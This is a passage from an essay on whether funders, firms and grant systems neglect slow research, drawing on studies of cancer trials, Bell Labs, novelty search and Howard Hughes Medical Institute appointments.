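Nintil calls this the halting problem in science, after Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell whether a computer program will ever finish. Nearly all funders respond by paying for a fixed term and then reviewing the work. Bush's plan included periodic reviews, and Weaver's foundation and the programme Braben ran at BP both used fixed terms.

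The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds biomedical scientists for seven-year terms and renews more than 80% of them. Its scientists have regarded the first review as lenient, with reviewers looking more for new and uncertain projects than for achievements. Scientists who fail a review still get two years of reduced funding, so they have less reason to spend the end of each term securing other money in case they aren't renewed. Economists have compared these scientists with others on ordinary grants to see whether such terms lead to bolder work.

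Fixed terms can discourage long projects even when the reviewers are wise. A scientist with a ten-year idea and a five-year term may choose something that will look good by the fourth year. Nintil discusses a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. In the model, the supply of projects doesn't depend on the funder's behaviour, but a funder known for stopping projects early may never receive proposals for slow ones.

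A review can also delay bold work without preventing it. Suppose the researcher from the earlier example has ten periods, and she loses her job if she fails in the first but faces no reviews after that. If the new method's chance of working is between 10% and 33%, she does best to use the known method until she passes the review and then try the new one. Universities offer a similar bargain with tenure, which relies on people still wanting to take risks after years of choosing safe problems.

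Funders can reduce these costs by making terms longer, but a move from five-year to ten-year terms doubles what a funder spends on someone who has stopped trying before it finds out. No length of term avoids both problems. The right length depends on how common idleness is and how long good projects take, which a funder can learn only by waiting.

### Protecting the funder

Long terms are of little use if the funder runs out of money or patience. An institution with an endowment can live on the returns from money it has invested, so it does not have to win over a donor or a parliament every year. An endowment does not protect it against bad markets. By Bush's figures, research spending at endowed institutes fell from $5.2 million in 1930 to $4.5 million in 1940, while spending at universities and colleges rose by half. An endowment can also keep an institute going long after its field has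 stopped making progress, because the institute does not have to convince anyone outside.

A mission agency is a government body that funds research for a purpose such as health or defence, and that purpose protects it. Politicians who want a cure for cancer have a reason to keep funding the agency even when individual projects fail. But they also have a reason to question work with no clear benefit to cancer patients, such as a mathematician's. For this reason Bush wanted to keep basic research out of agencies with other work to do, though he justified such research to the President by promising new medicines, weapons and jobs.

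Bush also wanted a single agency for basic research, because he thought that dividing the sciences among several would hold them back. Polanyi thought that the number of funders made no difference as long as they all followed scientific opinion. But if scientific opinion wrongly rejects a project, funders who follow it will all turn the project down. Suppose that an odd proposal has a 10% chance with any one funder. If ten funders decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 65%. If all ten follow the advice of the same reviewers, it stays at about 10%. So for unorthodox work, the number of funders matters less than whether they disagree. Tsvi complains that they don't disagree, since every funder backs the top of the same list.

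Congress took five years to create Bush's agency, the National Science Foundation. France Córdova, a later director, writes in her foreword to Bush's report that the Office of Naval Research, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health expanded their own research in the meantime, so the foundation never became the single funder he had planned. American scientists could apply to several agencies with different purposes, which may have been better for unusual projects than Bush's plan.

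## The view that short steps reach the same discoveries

Protected funding would matter much less if researchers could reach the same discoveries through a series of steps that each bring a reward soon. Some computer scientists, a historian of research funding and a group of AI entrepreneurs have each argued for something close to this, though they disagree about whether anyone should fund research driven by curiosity, among other things. But the conclusion follows only if there is no long stretch without reward before the discovery.

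### The lower peak

A simple landscape shows why such a stretch matters. Ten places lie in a row, and the height of each represents the reward a researcher gets for reaching it.

| Place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

A climber in fog can see only the neighbouring places, and she moves only uphill. From place 0 she climbs to place 2 and stops, because both neighbouring places are lower. To reach the summit at place 9, she would have to walk through four places lower than place 2, and only her fifth step would take her higher than where she stopped.

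She could cross if someone paid her for those steps, but patience isn't the only way to reach the summit. A climber who starts at place 5 walks straight up to it. If one climber starts at each of the ten places, five of them reach it. A civilisation with varied researchers may therefore not need patient ones, as long as one of them already works on the right slope.

The valley can also become a gentle climb if another industry finds its own use for the work at places 3 to 6 and pays enough for it. Computer gamers did this for AI by paying for the kind of chip it later needed. Real research also offers far more than two directions, so there may be a route around the valley.

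The view can therefore be right even if there are some gaps, but only if every gap is short and cheap enough for the most patient funder available, or closes by itself.

### Stepping stones

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that a distant goal is a poor guide because the steps that lead to it often don't resemble it. They recommend collecting interesting discoveries, which they call stepping stones, and seeing where they lead. Stanley gave an example to Jim O'Shaughnessy in *The Trap of the Objective*, a 2025 podcast episode. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes weren't trying to compute anything. Stanley thinks that if someone in 1850 had told brilliant scientists to forget about tubes and build a computer, the world would have ended up with neither.

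The argument grew out of experiments with computer programs. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, put a simulated robot in a maze with a small neural network to steer it. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly picked the networks with the highest scores and made slightly altered copies of them. In one version, a network scored well if the robot finished close to the exit. In the other, called *novelty search*, it scored well if the robot finished somewhere new. The program measured novelty as

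ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the robot's finishing point, μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing points of other robots, including earlier ones kept in an archive, and dist is the squared distance between two points. A robot that finished far from all the others got a high score even if it had moved away from the exit.

The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit. To escape, the robot had to go through areas where it scored much lower for closeness, like the climber crossing the valley. Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that chose networks at random.

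| Maze | Solved when rewarding closeness | Solved when rewarding novelty | Solved when choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 3 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 runs | 5 of 100 runs | not tried |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the exit worked no better than choosing at random. Novelty search solved it almost every time, after an average of about 35,000 trials. It also taught a simulated two-legged robot to walk farther, an average of 4.0 metres compared with 2.9.

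The last row of the table shows where the method fails. With the walls gone, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, which taught it nothing about the maze. Research also offers plenty of uninformative novelty, since anyone can measure something that nobody has bothered to measure. Stanley answers that people don't have to chase novelty blindly. He regards a scientist's sense of what is interesting as the opposite of random, because it draws on decades of experience.

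Stanley saw people use this sense on Picbreeder, a website where a couple of thousand visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. He once picked an alien's face because he wanted more aliens. Over several generations the eyes slid down until they looked like wheels, and the picture became a car. He would never have started from a face if he had wanted a car. His team found in the site's records that almost every notable picture had descended from one that looked nothing like it.

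These experiments are good evidence that aiming straight at a goal can fail, but weaker evidence that short rewarded steps are enough. The program scored every robot as soon as it stopped, and almost nothing was lost when a trial failed. A visitor to Picbreeder waited moments for the next pictures. Rewarding novelty helps researchers through a period without measurable progress if they find something new to show along the way. The mathematician with half a proof has nothing new to show, so a funder who rewarded novelty would have nothing to reward.

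Stanley doesn't oppose patience. He complained to O'Shaughnessy that agencies such as the National Science Foundation ask applicants what their research will deliver, which prevents him from proposing his most interesting ideas. He doesn't mind some grants working that way, but he wants some of the money to go to research whose outcome nobody knows. In an article from the University of Central Florida, where he was a professor, he blames a culture of accountability for making funders afraid of such work.

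This is close to what Flexner wanted, and it would justify paying a curious scientist for years. Stanley would disagree with someone like Tsvi about what the scientist should do with the time. He would worry about a researcher who spent twenty years trying to reach AGI, but not about one who spent them on a puzzle that stayed interesting and happened to lead to it.

### Whether private money would do the job

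Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, argued in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) that governments don't have to pay for science. In his view industry and private patrons will fund it unaided, and public money displaces theirs. He even thought that public money displaces more than it adds, which would mean that a country spending more of it on science ends up with less research funding in total.

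A defender of Kealey can reply to Nelson and Arrow that published science is less free than it looks. A firm often needs scientists of its own to understand and use other people's discoveries, and it may have to let them do research to keep them. But even if Kealey is right, he has shown only that patient funding doesn't have to come from the state. A rich patron who supports an astronomer for life also provides protected funding.

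If he is right about displacement, private research spending should fall when public spending rises. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined this in *The Returns to Government R&D*, using US data from 1948 to 2021. They reviewed every major postwar change in the research budgets of five federal agencies and picked out those that were largely unexpected and had no obvious link to the state of the economy. They then followed the economy for up to 15 years after each one. Comparing years of high and low public spending instead would have been misleading, because Congress may change research budgets for reasons that also affect the economy.

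Private research spending went up after these increases in public spending. The rise was small when the money was for civilian research and larger when it was for defence research, but the defence rise later reversed. Patents and the number of researchers also rose after increases in civilian funding, so the extra money did more than raise scientists' pay.

Civilian research also made businesses more productive, meaning that they got more output from the same labour and equipment. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return at between 140% and 210%. A rough calculation shows where such a figure comes from. They estimate that adding 1% to the country's stock of publicly funded civilian research raises output by about 0.06%. That stock has averaged 3.9% of a year's national output, so an extra dollar of it adds about

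0.06 / 0.039 = 1.54

dollars of output a year, a return of 154%. They could not get a reliable estimate for defence research.

The gain in productivity became clear only after 8 to 15 years. The firm in the earlier example, which discounted at 10% and kept a fifth of the value, would wait no more than seven years. The delay therefore fits the idea that governments pay for things firms would pass over. However, most of the extra civilian money went to the space agency NASA, followed by the National Institutes of Health. A space programme may pass a milestone every few months, so a high return to public research in general is weak evidence about the return to research with long feedback intervals.

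Dyèvre (2023), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, studied individual firms instead of the whole economy. He matched 9,961 firms listed on North American stock exchanges to 3.1 million patents, covering 1950 to 2020. When a war or the space race changed a federal agency's budget, firms working on technologies close to that agency's were more exposed to the change than other firms were. A 1% fall in the knowledge reaching firms from public research lowered their productivity growth by 0.03% to 0.08%.

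Dyèvre's second test relied on some patent examiners being more lenient than others. Applications are assigned to examiners largely by chance, so chance also affects how many new patents appear in the fields near a firm. This let him measure the effects of publicly and privately funded research by the same method, and he found that publicly funded research raised other firms' productivity two to three times as much. Publicly funded patents were also more than twice as likely to build on scientific papers. In a model based on his estimates, the decline in public research accounts for about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since 1950. That figure is less certain than the others because it depends on the model's assumptions and on large listed companies, which are not typical of American business.

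Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that studies of a single programme may not represent public research as a whole, so the breadth of these two studies is useful. Narrower studies also provide evidence against displacement. The French government spent billions of euros on clusters of academic research. Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues found in *From Public Labs to Private Firms* that the quarter of firms whose work was closest to the funded science increased their own research effort by 20% relative to the quarter furthest away. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews about twenty years of such studies and concludes that public support generally leads firms to spend more of their own money.

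The evidence is therefore strongly against Kealey's claim that public money drives out a larger amount of business research. His claim about patrons is harder to test. These studies measure how firms respond to modest changes in public funding, in countries where governments already pay for a great deal of science. They can't show how much private donors would have given if governments had never funded science.

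### What was bound to be invented

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that each invention needs earlier ones, which fixes the order, and that once the earlier ones exist, somebody will take the next step for the money or power it offers.

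The essay's main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. By the essay's estimate, the computing power to train an AI model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. Kelly (2010) had used the same kind of evidence to argue that if history started again, a very similar sequence of inventions would follow.

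Such cases show that civilisation rarely depends on one inventor. People would still have had telephones if Bell had given up. But these cases mostly show what happens once the groundwork exists. As Flexner said, Marconi was inevitable too, but only after Maxwell and Hertz. A list of inventions also leaves out whatever nobody has invented, so it can't show that incentives eventually lead to every discovery worth making.

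Barnett and colleagues discuss a difficult case for their view, human cloning, which has been feasible for about a generation but which nobody has developed. They reply that cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a real advantage, so its absence is weak evidence about technologies that bring quick benefits. That defence is reasonable, but it limits their claim to technologies with quick and large advantages. If slow benefits can explain why nobody has pursued cloning, they could also explain why nobody pursues a slow line of research.

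People who hold this view are confident about AI because automating work would be so valuable. But a large eventual reward doesn't by itself lead people to give up work that already makes money. For incentives alone to produce AGI, either the steps toward it must bring in money, or investors must value AGI enough to fund work that earns less for a while. Language models have met the first condition so far, since companies can sell each improvement.

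Critics of the essay mostly object to its fatalism. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can still influence which technologies come first. Kulveit thinks that humanity could become better at acting together, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose its own route. If they are right, a civilisation able to hold back from a profitable technology might also be able to fund slow research through the years when it makes no profit.

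How much this matters for AGI depends on how long researchers must work between rewarded results. Scott Alexander guesses that AI companies would lose only a few months if scaling stopped working, which implies a short gap, while Tsvi expects years of work with little to show. Researchers using the current approach can't tell how long the unrewarded work would last, or whether it would lead to a better approach, and somebody may have to fund part of that work to find out.

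## Whether firms and investors pass over slow projects

It is hard to find out whether firms avoid slow projects, because a project that nobody starts leaves no record. Even with a list of neglected ideas, an economist could not easily tell whether firms had rejected them because they were slow, the science was too hard or the customers were too few. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) partly got round this problem in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* by studying cancer research. Doctors classify cancers by the organ where they began and how far they have spread. Each class of patients could have its own drugs, so researchers can count the trials for each class, even when there are very few. The patients' usual survival time also predicts how long a trial will take, because American regulators normally want evidence that a new cancer drug lengthens life.

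Two prostate cancer trials published in the same medical journal in 2011 show the difference. Cougar Biotechnology, a private firm, paid for a three-year trial of a treatment for metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body. The treatment added 3.9 months to patients' lives. The National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for localised cancer, which has not spread. About 80% of patients with localised cancer survive for at least five years.

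### Patents that run out before the drug is ready

Budish and colleagues divide research and development into invention, which ends when there is something to patent, and commercialisation, which ends when there is something to sell. The *commercialisation lag* is the time between the invention and the first sale. An American patent lasts 20 years from the date of application, and drug companies apply before they begin trials because a rival might otherwise patent the drug first. Each extra year of trials therefore leaves the firm one year less to sell the drug without competition from cheap copies.

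*Corporate short-termism*, a firm's tendency to discount future profit more heavily than its owners or society would, makes the remaining years look less valuable still. Suppose that the firm's profit disappears as soon as the patent ends. In the model, the protected years are then worth

F = p × (f^L − f^20) / (1 − f)

to the firm, while the drug's whole useful life is worth

S = p × s^L / (1 − s)

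to society. Both are numbers of years, with less weight on later ones. L is the commercialisation lag and p is the chance that the drug succeeds. The weight that society gives each year relative to the year before is s, which is below 1 because people prefer benefits sooner and because a better drug may come along. The firm's own weight is f. It equals s if the firm is as patient as society, and is lower if the firm is short-termist.

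The table assumes, purely for illustration, that s is 0.95 and that an impatient firm's f is 5% lower than that.

| Years from patent to first sale | Years of protection left | F as a share of S, patient firm | F as a share of S, impatient firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 58% | 36% |
| 10 | 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 18 | 2 | 10% | 4% |
| 20 or more | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Society also has reason to prefer quick projects, since with these figures a drug that takes 18 years to reach patients is worth less than half as much to society as one that takes three. But the drug's value to the firm falls much faster with delay. If patents started at the first sale and firms were as patient as society, delay would reduce F and S by the same proportion and would not push firms towards the wrong projects.

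The earlier formula for the longest wait a firm can accept assumed that the firm captures a fixed share of a project's value. For patented drugs, that share shrinks during the wait, so the real limit is shorter. Budish and colleagues give the example of a vaccine for 20-year-old men that would prevent prostate cancer, which mostly affects men over 50. The vaccine could be enormously valuable, but its patent would expire during the trial, so a firm would profit more from a drug that gave dying patients two more months.

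### What happened in cancer research

The National Cancer Institute keeps a registry of cancer trials that lists which patients can join each one. Budish and colleagues matched its entries for 1973 to 2011 to American records of how long patients survived. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients with metastatic cancer, about 10% of whom survive for five years, and just over 6,000 to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. More than 17,000 trials enrolled people whose cancer had come back and whose prospects were very poor. Only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

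The pattern also held across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Each extra ten percentage points of five-year survival was associated with about 9% fewer trials, and the relationship became slightly stronger when Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients.

Firms would have had a good reason for this if scientists had fewer promising ideas for early cancers. Blood cancers help test that explanation because regulators accept blood counts and related measures for leukaemias and lymphomas as a *surrogate endpoint*, an early sign that stands in for longer life. Trials can then be short even if patients live for many years. Among these cancers, those with better survival did not have fewer trials. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This makes it less likely that blood cancers attract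 research simply because they are easier to treat.

Even a perfectly patient funder would start more trials if trials became shorter, so the evidence from blood cancers doesn't show that firms are too impatient. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private trials with public ones. Each increase of ten percentage points in the survival rate was associated with about 9% fewer public trials and 13% fewer private trials. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known funder that lasted more than 20 years, which is longer than a patent's term.

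The registry named no funder for about half the trials. This would distort the comparison only if whether a funder was named depended on how long patients lived, which Budish and colleagues had no reason to expect. Public agencies may also have chosen slow trials because firms neglected them. In that case, firms still passed over slow projects, but the gap between 9% and 13% is not a good measure of how far they fell short of what society would want.

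Drugs that prevent cancer should be the most neglected, since their trials have to wait for healthy people to fall ill. Budish and colleagues looked at all six that American regulators had approved. Two, including tamoxifen for women at high risk of breast cancer, relied mainly on publicly funded trials. The other four relied on surrogate endpoints. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, could show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, without waiting to count tumours. No firm had brought any of the six to market by paying for a long trial itself.

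### The cost of slow trials

Survival improved more between 1973 and 2003 for blood cancers than for other cancers. Budish and colleagues calculate that if survival had improved as much for the other cancers, their patients' five-year survival rate would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about 1.07 more years of life per patient. Across all patients diagnosed with those other cancers in the United States in 2003, this adds up to about 890,000 lost years of life.

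The estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70,000 to 1.7 million years. It assumes that blood cancer treatment progressed faster because its trials were shorter. It also counts the years lost to slow trials, not just those lost to firms' bias against them. Some would have been lost even if every funder had been as patient as society.

The study can't establish how much of the bias comes from patents and how much from short-termism. This matters for correcting it, because starting the patent at the first sale would remove the first cause but leave short-termism in place. American law has moved partway towards such a change. A 1984 act extends the patents on some drugs by half a year for every year in trials, with a maximum extension of five years, and a 2010 act protects some biological drugs from copies for 12 years after approval. Surrogate endpoints and subsidies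 for slow trials would help whichever cause is larger.

A surrogate helps only if it predicts longer life. The level of a protein called PSA rises with the extent of prostate cancer, but a drug that lowers it may not help anyone live longer. Finding a reliable surrogate can itself take decades. The Framingham Heart Study, funded by the American government, followed people for many years and identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Drug companies could then get results from trials of heart drugs sooner, by measuring blood pressure and cholesterol instead of waiting to count deaths. No single company had much reason to pay for the study, because its rivals would have benefited just as much.

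Cancer trials also begin after someone has invented a drug. They are therefore good evidence about how firms treat long development, but only indirect evidence about earlier research, when there is nothing to patent and nobody knows what product might result.

### Bell Labs and other corporate laboratories

Some large companies used to do a lot of that earlier research. The most famous corporate laboratory was Bell Labs, where scientists invented the transistor in 1947. It belonged to AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly.

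AT&T's local telephone companies paid AT&T a fee under license contracts. In return, they received rights to all of AT&T's patents and to Bell Labs' research, as Judge Mercure explained in a 1999 New York court opinion. State regulators decided how much of the fee the local companies could add to customers' bills, which was the basic question in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Final Opinion (License Contract Issues)* (1979). Telephone users therefore helped to pay for Bell Labs, somewhat as taxpayers support a public laboratory, and those who objected could not switch to a company that spent less on research.

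Being a monopoly also gave AT&T time. Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, credits Bell Labs' management with giving scientists a lot of freedom in basic research from the end of the Second World War to the mid-1960s, as long as their topics might help improve AT&T's products and services. According to another contribution to the same exchange in *Physics Today*, a typical AT&T product of the 1950s had a life of about 20 years, and the company often waited to introduce new inventions. The government broke up AT&T in 1984. By 1996 competition had cut product life to about six months, and Lucent, which then owned Bell Labs, couldn't afford as much research as AT&T had funded.

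The monopoly that allowed AT&T to be patient also hurt its customers in other ways. According to the National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), the company stopped them from attaching other firms' equipment until the government intervened, and it adopted some of Bell Labs' own inventions slowly or not at all. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that American patenting related to telecommunications rose by 19% after the break-up, because companies outside the old Bell System patented more. Bell's successors patented less, though their number of top inventions did not fall. The break-up was therefore good for telecommunications invention overall. But patent counts can't show whether anyone took over Bell Labs' slower research in physics, which may lead to no patent for decades.

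Bell Labs shows that a company can support slow research for a long time, but few companies have customers who cannot leave and regulators who let them charge those customers for research, as AT&T did. Corporate science has also declined in companies that never had these privileges. *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, a Duke University Fuqua School of Business interview with Ashish Arora about his work with Sharon Belenzon, reports that only a few world-class corporate laboratories are left.

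Short-termism is only one possible reason that large firms withdrew from research. In the Fuqua School interview, Arora says they were mostly acting rationally. When General Electric opened its laboratory in 1900, very few university scientists knew what would make a good light bulb filament, so the company had to find out for itself. After the Second World War, universities grew, and firms could increasingly rely on them for discoveries and trained scientists. Government orders, which had helped corporate laboratories develop the laser and the microprocessor, shrank in some industries when the Cold War ended.

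Arora adds that global trade made it easier for competitors to exploit a firm's discoveries and encouraged firms to make fewer kinds of product. By Nelson's and Arrow's reasoning, both changes would reduce research even if managers were as patient as ever. He also mentions that some scholars blame pressure from hedge funds, but presents this only as a possible further cause.

A withdrawal from research that made sense for each firm could still be bad for the economy. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, used citations in patents to measure how much inventors draw on scientific papers. They found that inventors' use of novel science has declined as large firms have withdrawn from research, especially in the physical sciences. Start-ups with venture capital have partly filled the gap in the life sciences and information technology,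 but neither they nor large firms have filled it in chemicals and materials. This is a correlation and may partly reflect which fields had better commercial prospects, but it suggests that start-ups take over corporate research selectively.

### Whether companies are too impatient in general

Budish and colleagues cite Shai Bernstein's finding that companies on the stock market do lower-quality research than privately held ones. That fits the idea that shareholders make managers impatient, but Bernstein had no direct measure of how long projects took. Short-termism is hard to test because it consists largely of managers' decisions that shareholders can't see. If a manager cancels a promising project to improve this year's profit, shareholders don't learn what the company would have earned from it in fifteen years.

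Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, looked instead for the damage that such decisions should eventually do. In his 2018 essay "Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?", he points out that critics had been accusing companies of neglecting the future since about 1980. Corporate profits were nevertheless close to a record share of American output, when they should have fallen if the critics were right. Venture capitalists should also have earned exceptional returns from the good long-term projects that companies passed up, but their returns since the late 1990s had not been exceptional. Share prices were high relative to current earnings, which suggested that investors were not ignoring distant profits.

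Kaplan's evidence makes it hard to believe that American companies as a whole have been sacrificing large future profits for decades, but it is weaker evidence about very slow projects. Companies can make high profits because they face little competition. A venture capital fund usually has to return its investors' money after about ten years, so it would find it hard to profit from a project that takes twenty.

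Kaplan and Budish's team could also both be right. Kaplan looks for signs that companies miss projects that would have made money. Even a patient company or investor would make little money from a vaccine whose patent expires during the trial, so its absence would not show up in profits or venture capital returns. If Kaplan is right that short-termism is rare, patents probably explain more of the shortage of slow cancer trials.

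### When investors wait

Biotechnology companies often go for years without selling anything. Moderna, an American firm founded in 2010, had no approved product when it went public in 2018, and its first, a COVID-19 vaccine, reached patients in December 2020. Its investors waited a long time, but they didn't pay for all of the slow work. Arora and Belenzon point out in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2023) that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did some of the foundational research behind messenger RNA vaccines, and that Moderna received substantial government research funding.

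Drug investors can also wait because they can use trial results to decide whether to continue. Suppose a drug needs three trials, costing 10, 30 and 60, and has an even chance of passing each. If it passes all three, it is worth 500. The chance of that is one in eight, so the average payoff is 62.5 (ignoring delay). An investor who had to commit the full 100 at the start should refuse. If she can stop after a failure, she always pays 10, pays 30 half the time and pays 60 a quarter of the time. Her average cost is then 40, so she should accept.

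She can also make a profit before the drug's first sale. Once the drug has passed the first trial, its chance of reaching the market is one in four. The payoff is then worth 125 on average and the remaining trials cost 60 on average, so another investor could reasonably pay up to 65 for a project on which she has spent 10. Many investments that look patient work this way, because even if a project takes fifteen years, each investor only needs to believe that someone else will want to buy it in three.

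This depends on a trial that the next investor trusts and on a patent or some other way to own the result. If an early trial gave no evidence of whether the drug worked, passing it wouldn't raise the price, and stopping after a failure would have no real benefit. If competitors could copy the drug and leave the investor with only a fifth of its value, the average payoff would be 12.5, and even the staged project would lose money.

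Arora thinks this is why the start-up system works worse for advanced materials than for drugs or software. Software companies quickly learn whether customers like a product, and biotechnology companies have clear technical milestones. A start-up that makes carbon nanofibres may know neither how to produce them in quantity nor who will buy them, and making them for spacecraft poses different problems from making them for ordinary aircraft. Investors therefore can't infer much from laboratory success about whether the company will sell anything. Such start-ups also need large firms as partners or buyers, but a firm that no longer does its own research may be unable to judge what they are offering.

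Private investors will wait years for a result if they can check progress along the way and own something valuable at the end. A large enough potential return may persuade some of them to accept vaguer signs of progress, as with neolabs, AI start-ups that raise money for research before they have a product. A long trial of a prevention drug gives investors few early signs of progress, and the patent may have expired by the time the trial ends. A mathematician with half a proof has no milestone to show them and nothing to patent.

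## Whether grants and careers push scientists towards quick results

University scientists can make a career out of discoveries that nobody owns, so expiring patents matter less to them than to drug companies. But most need a new grant every few years, and reviewers will want to know what they did with the last one.

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked the two that continued his earlier work. They unanimously opposed the third, a method for changing a chosen gene in mammalian cells, because they thought that DNA put into a cell would hardly ever find the matching stretch of the cell's own DNA. The NIH gave Capecchi the grant but urged him to drop the third project. He spent most of the money on it anyway. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay,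 Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) recounts that he expected to lose his funding if he had no strong results by the end of the grant. He had them by 1984, when the reviewers who renewed the grant wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the method.

The reviewers were wrong about the project, but an ordinary grant still paid for it. This kind of diversion is common. According to Nintil, scientists have usually done part of the proposed work before they apply, and they spend part of the grant on something else. They can therefore use a grant for a cautious project to fund a bold one, as long as the bold one is cheap and produces results before the next review. Capecchi needed four years, but if he had needed twelve, he would have had to get through two or three reviews with little to show. His story is also famous because the gamble worked, and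 scientists who took similar risks and failed have less reason to talk about them.

### Forgiving grants and bolder work

Azoulay and colleagues tested whether scientists take more risks when their funder tolerates failure, as Manso's model predicts. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in the 1990s, when its forgiving terms lasted five years instead of seven. The NIH's standard grant, the R01, funded more specific aims and ended at once if reviewers didn't renew it.

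Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work until 2006. The comparison group was 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. A direct comparison would have been unfair because the institute chose people who were already unusually successful, so the researchers gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records looked most like those of the institute's scientists. They also compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, not just how much each group published.

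By their preferred estimates, an appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. It also led to 35% more papers that were cited less than anything the scientist had published before. The institute's scientists changed the subjects of their papers more, and a wider range of journals cited their work. MIT News reports that they trained an average of 1.13 young scientists each who later won early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 for the prizewinners in the comparison group.

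Azoulay and colleagues emphasise the flops because, if the institute had merely picked the best scientists, that would explain the extra hits but not the extra flops. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the scientists also published 39% more papers. If those papers were of the same quality as before, there would be about 39% more flops, so an increase of 35% doesn't suggest that the typical paper had become riskier. The hits are harder to explain this way, because their share of all papers rose by about 40% (1.96 / 1.39 = 1.41).

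### Better terms or better scientists

Nintil's main objection is that the two groups were very different before the institute appointed anyone. The table gives the average for the institute's scientists as a multiple of the comparison group's average, without statistical adjustment.

| | Before the appointments | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 1.76 | 2.05 |
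| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 2.28 | 2.65 |

Before their appointments, the institute's scientists were already publishing more than twice as many top papers as the comparison group. Their lead grew afterwards, and the later figures understate the growth because they include papers from before the appointments. But since these scientists were already ahead, their lead might have grown anyway.

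Weighting the comparison group helps only if the records contain whatever the institute was looking for. The institute interviewed candidates, and its judges may have noticed things that a list of publications wouldn't show. Using the records, Azoulay and colleagues could explain only 16% of the variation in whom the institute chose.

Suppose two scientists each published four top papers in the past five years. One normally publishes four in that time, while the other normally publishes two and had a lucky run. Over the next five years, the first will probably publish about four and the second about two. If the institute could tell them apart and appointed the first, comparing the two would make the appointment appear to have doubled her output, even though it had no effect. Nintil suspects something like this because the comparison group published fewer top papers after the appointments,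 as one would expect if some of those scientists had been lucky.

The 96% figure also depends on the method. Another calculation gives 43%, and Azoulay and colleagues accept that it is less vulnerable to trends that began before the appointments. The gap also narrows when the institute's scientists are compared with 92 holders of the NIH's MERIT grants, which went to highly promising projects. MIT News reports that the institute's scientists published 50% more papers in the top 1% than the MERIT holders did, but about as many in the top 5%.

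Some of the contrast between the two funders was already out of date in 2011. Azoulay and colleagues wrote that a typical R01 lasted three years, a figure based on grants going back to 1960. Nintil found that fewer than 10% of R01s now run for three years or less, and that these were already uncommon when the paper appeared. The institute also gave its scientists more money and freedom, so even if the appointments caused every extra top paper, nobody could tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the extra time.

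The NIH took a similar approach with its Pioneer Award, which began in 2004. It pays for five years and asks applicants for a broad outline of their research instead of a detailed proposal. Evaluators compared the 35 winners from the first three years with several other groups, including unsuccessful finalists, and asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 papers. The experts rated the winners' papers much higher than those by similar scientists on R01s. Across all the measures, the winners did about as well as the Howard Hughes scientists and better than the finalists. The finalists had slightly weaker records to begin with, so this comparison doesn't isolate the award's effect either.

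Each Pioneer Award cost about twice as much as an R01. The same money spent on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more citations in total, so R01s would be the better choice for a funder who wanted steady progress. But the Pioneer winners' best papers drew more citations than the best papers from the random R01s, so the award might suit a funder who wanted a few exceptional discoveries.

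### Why citations say little about project length

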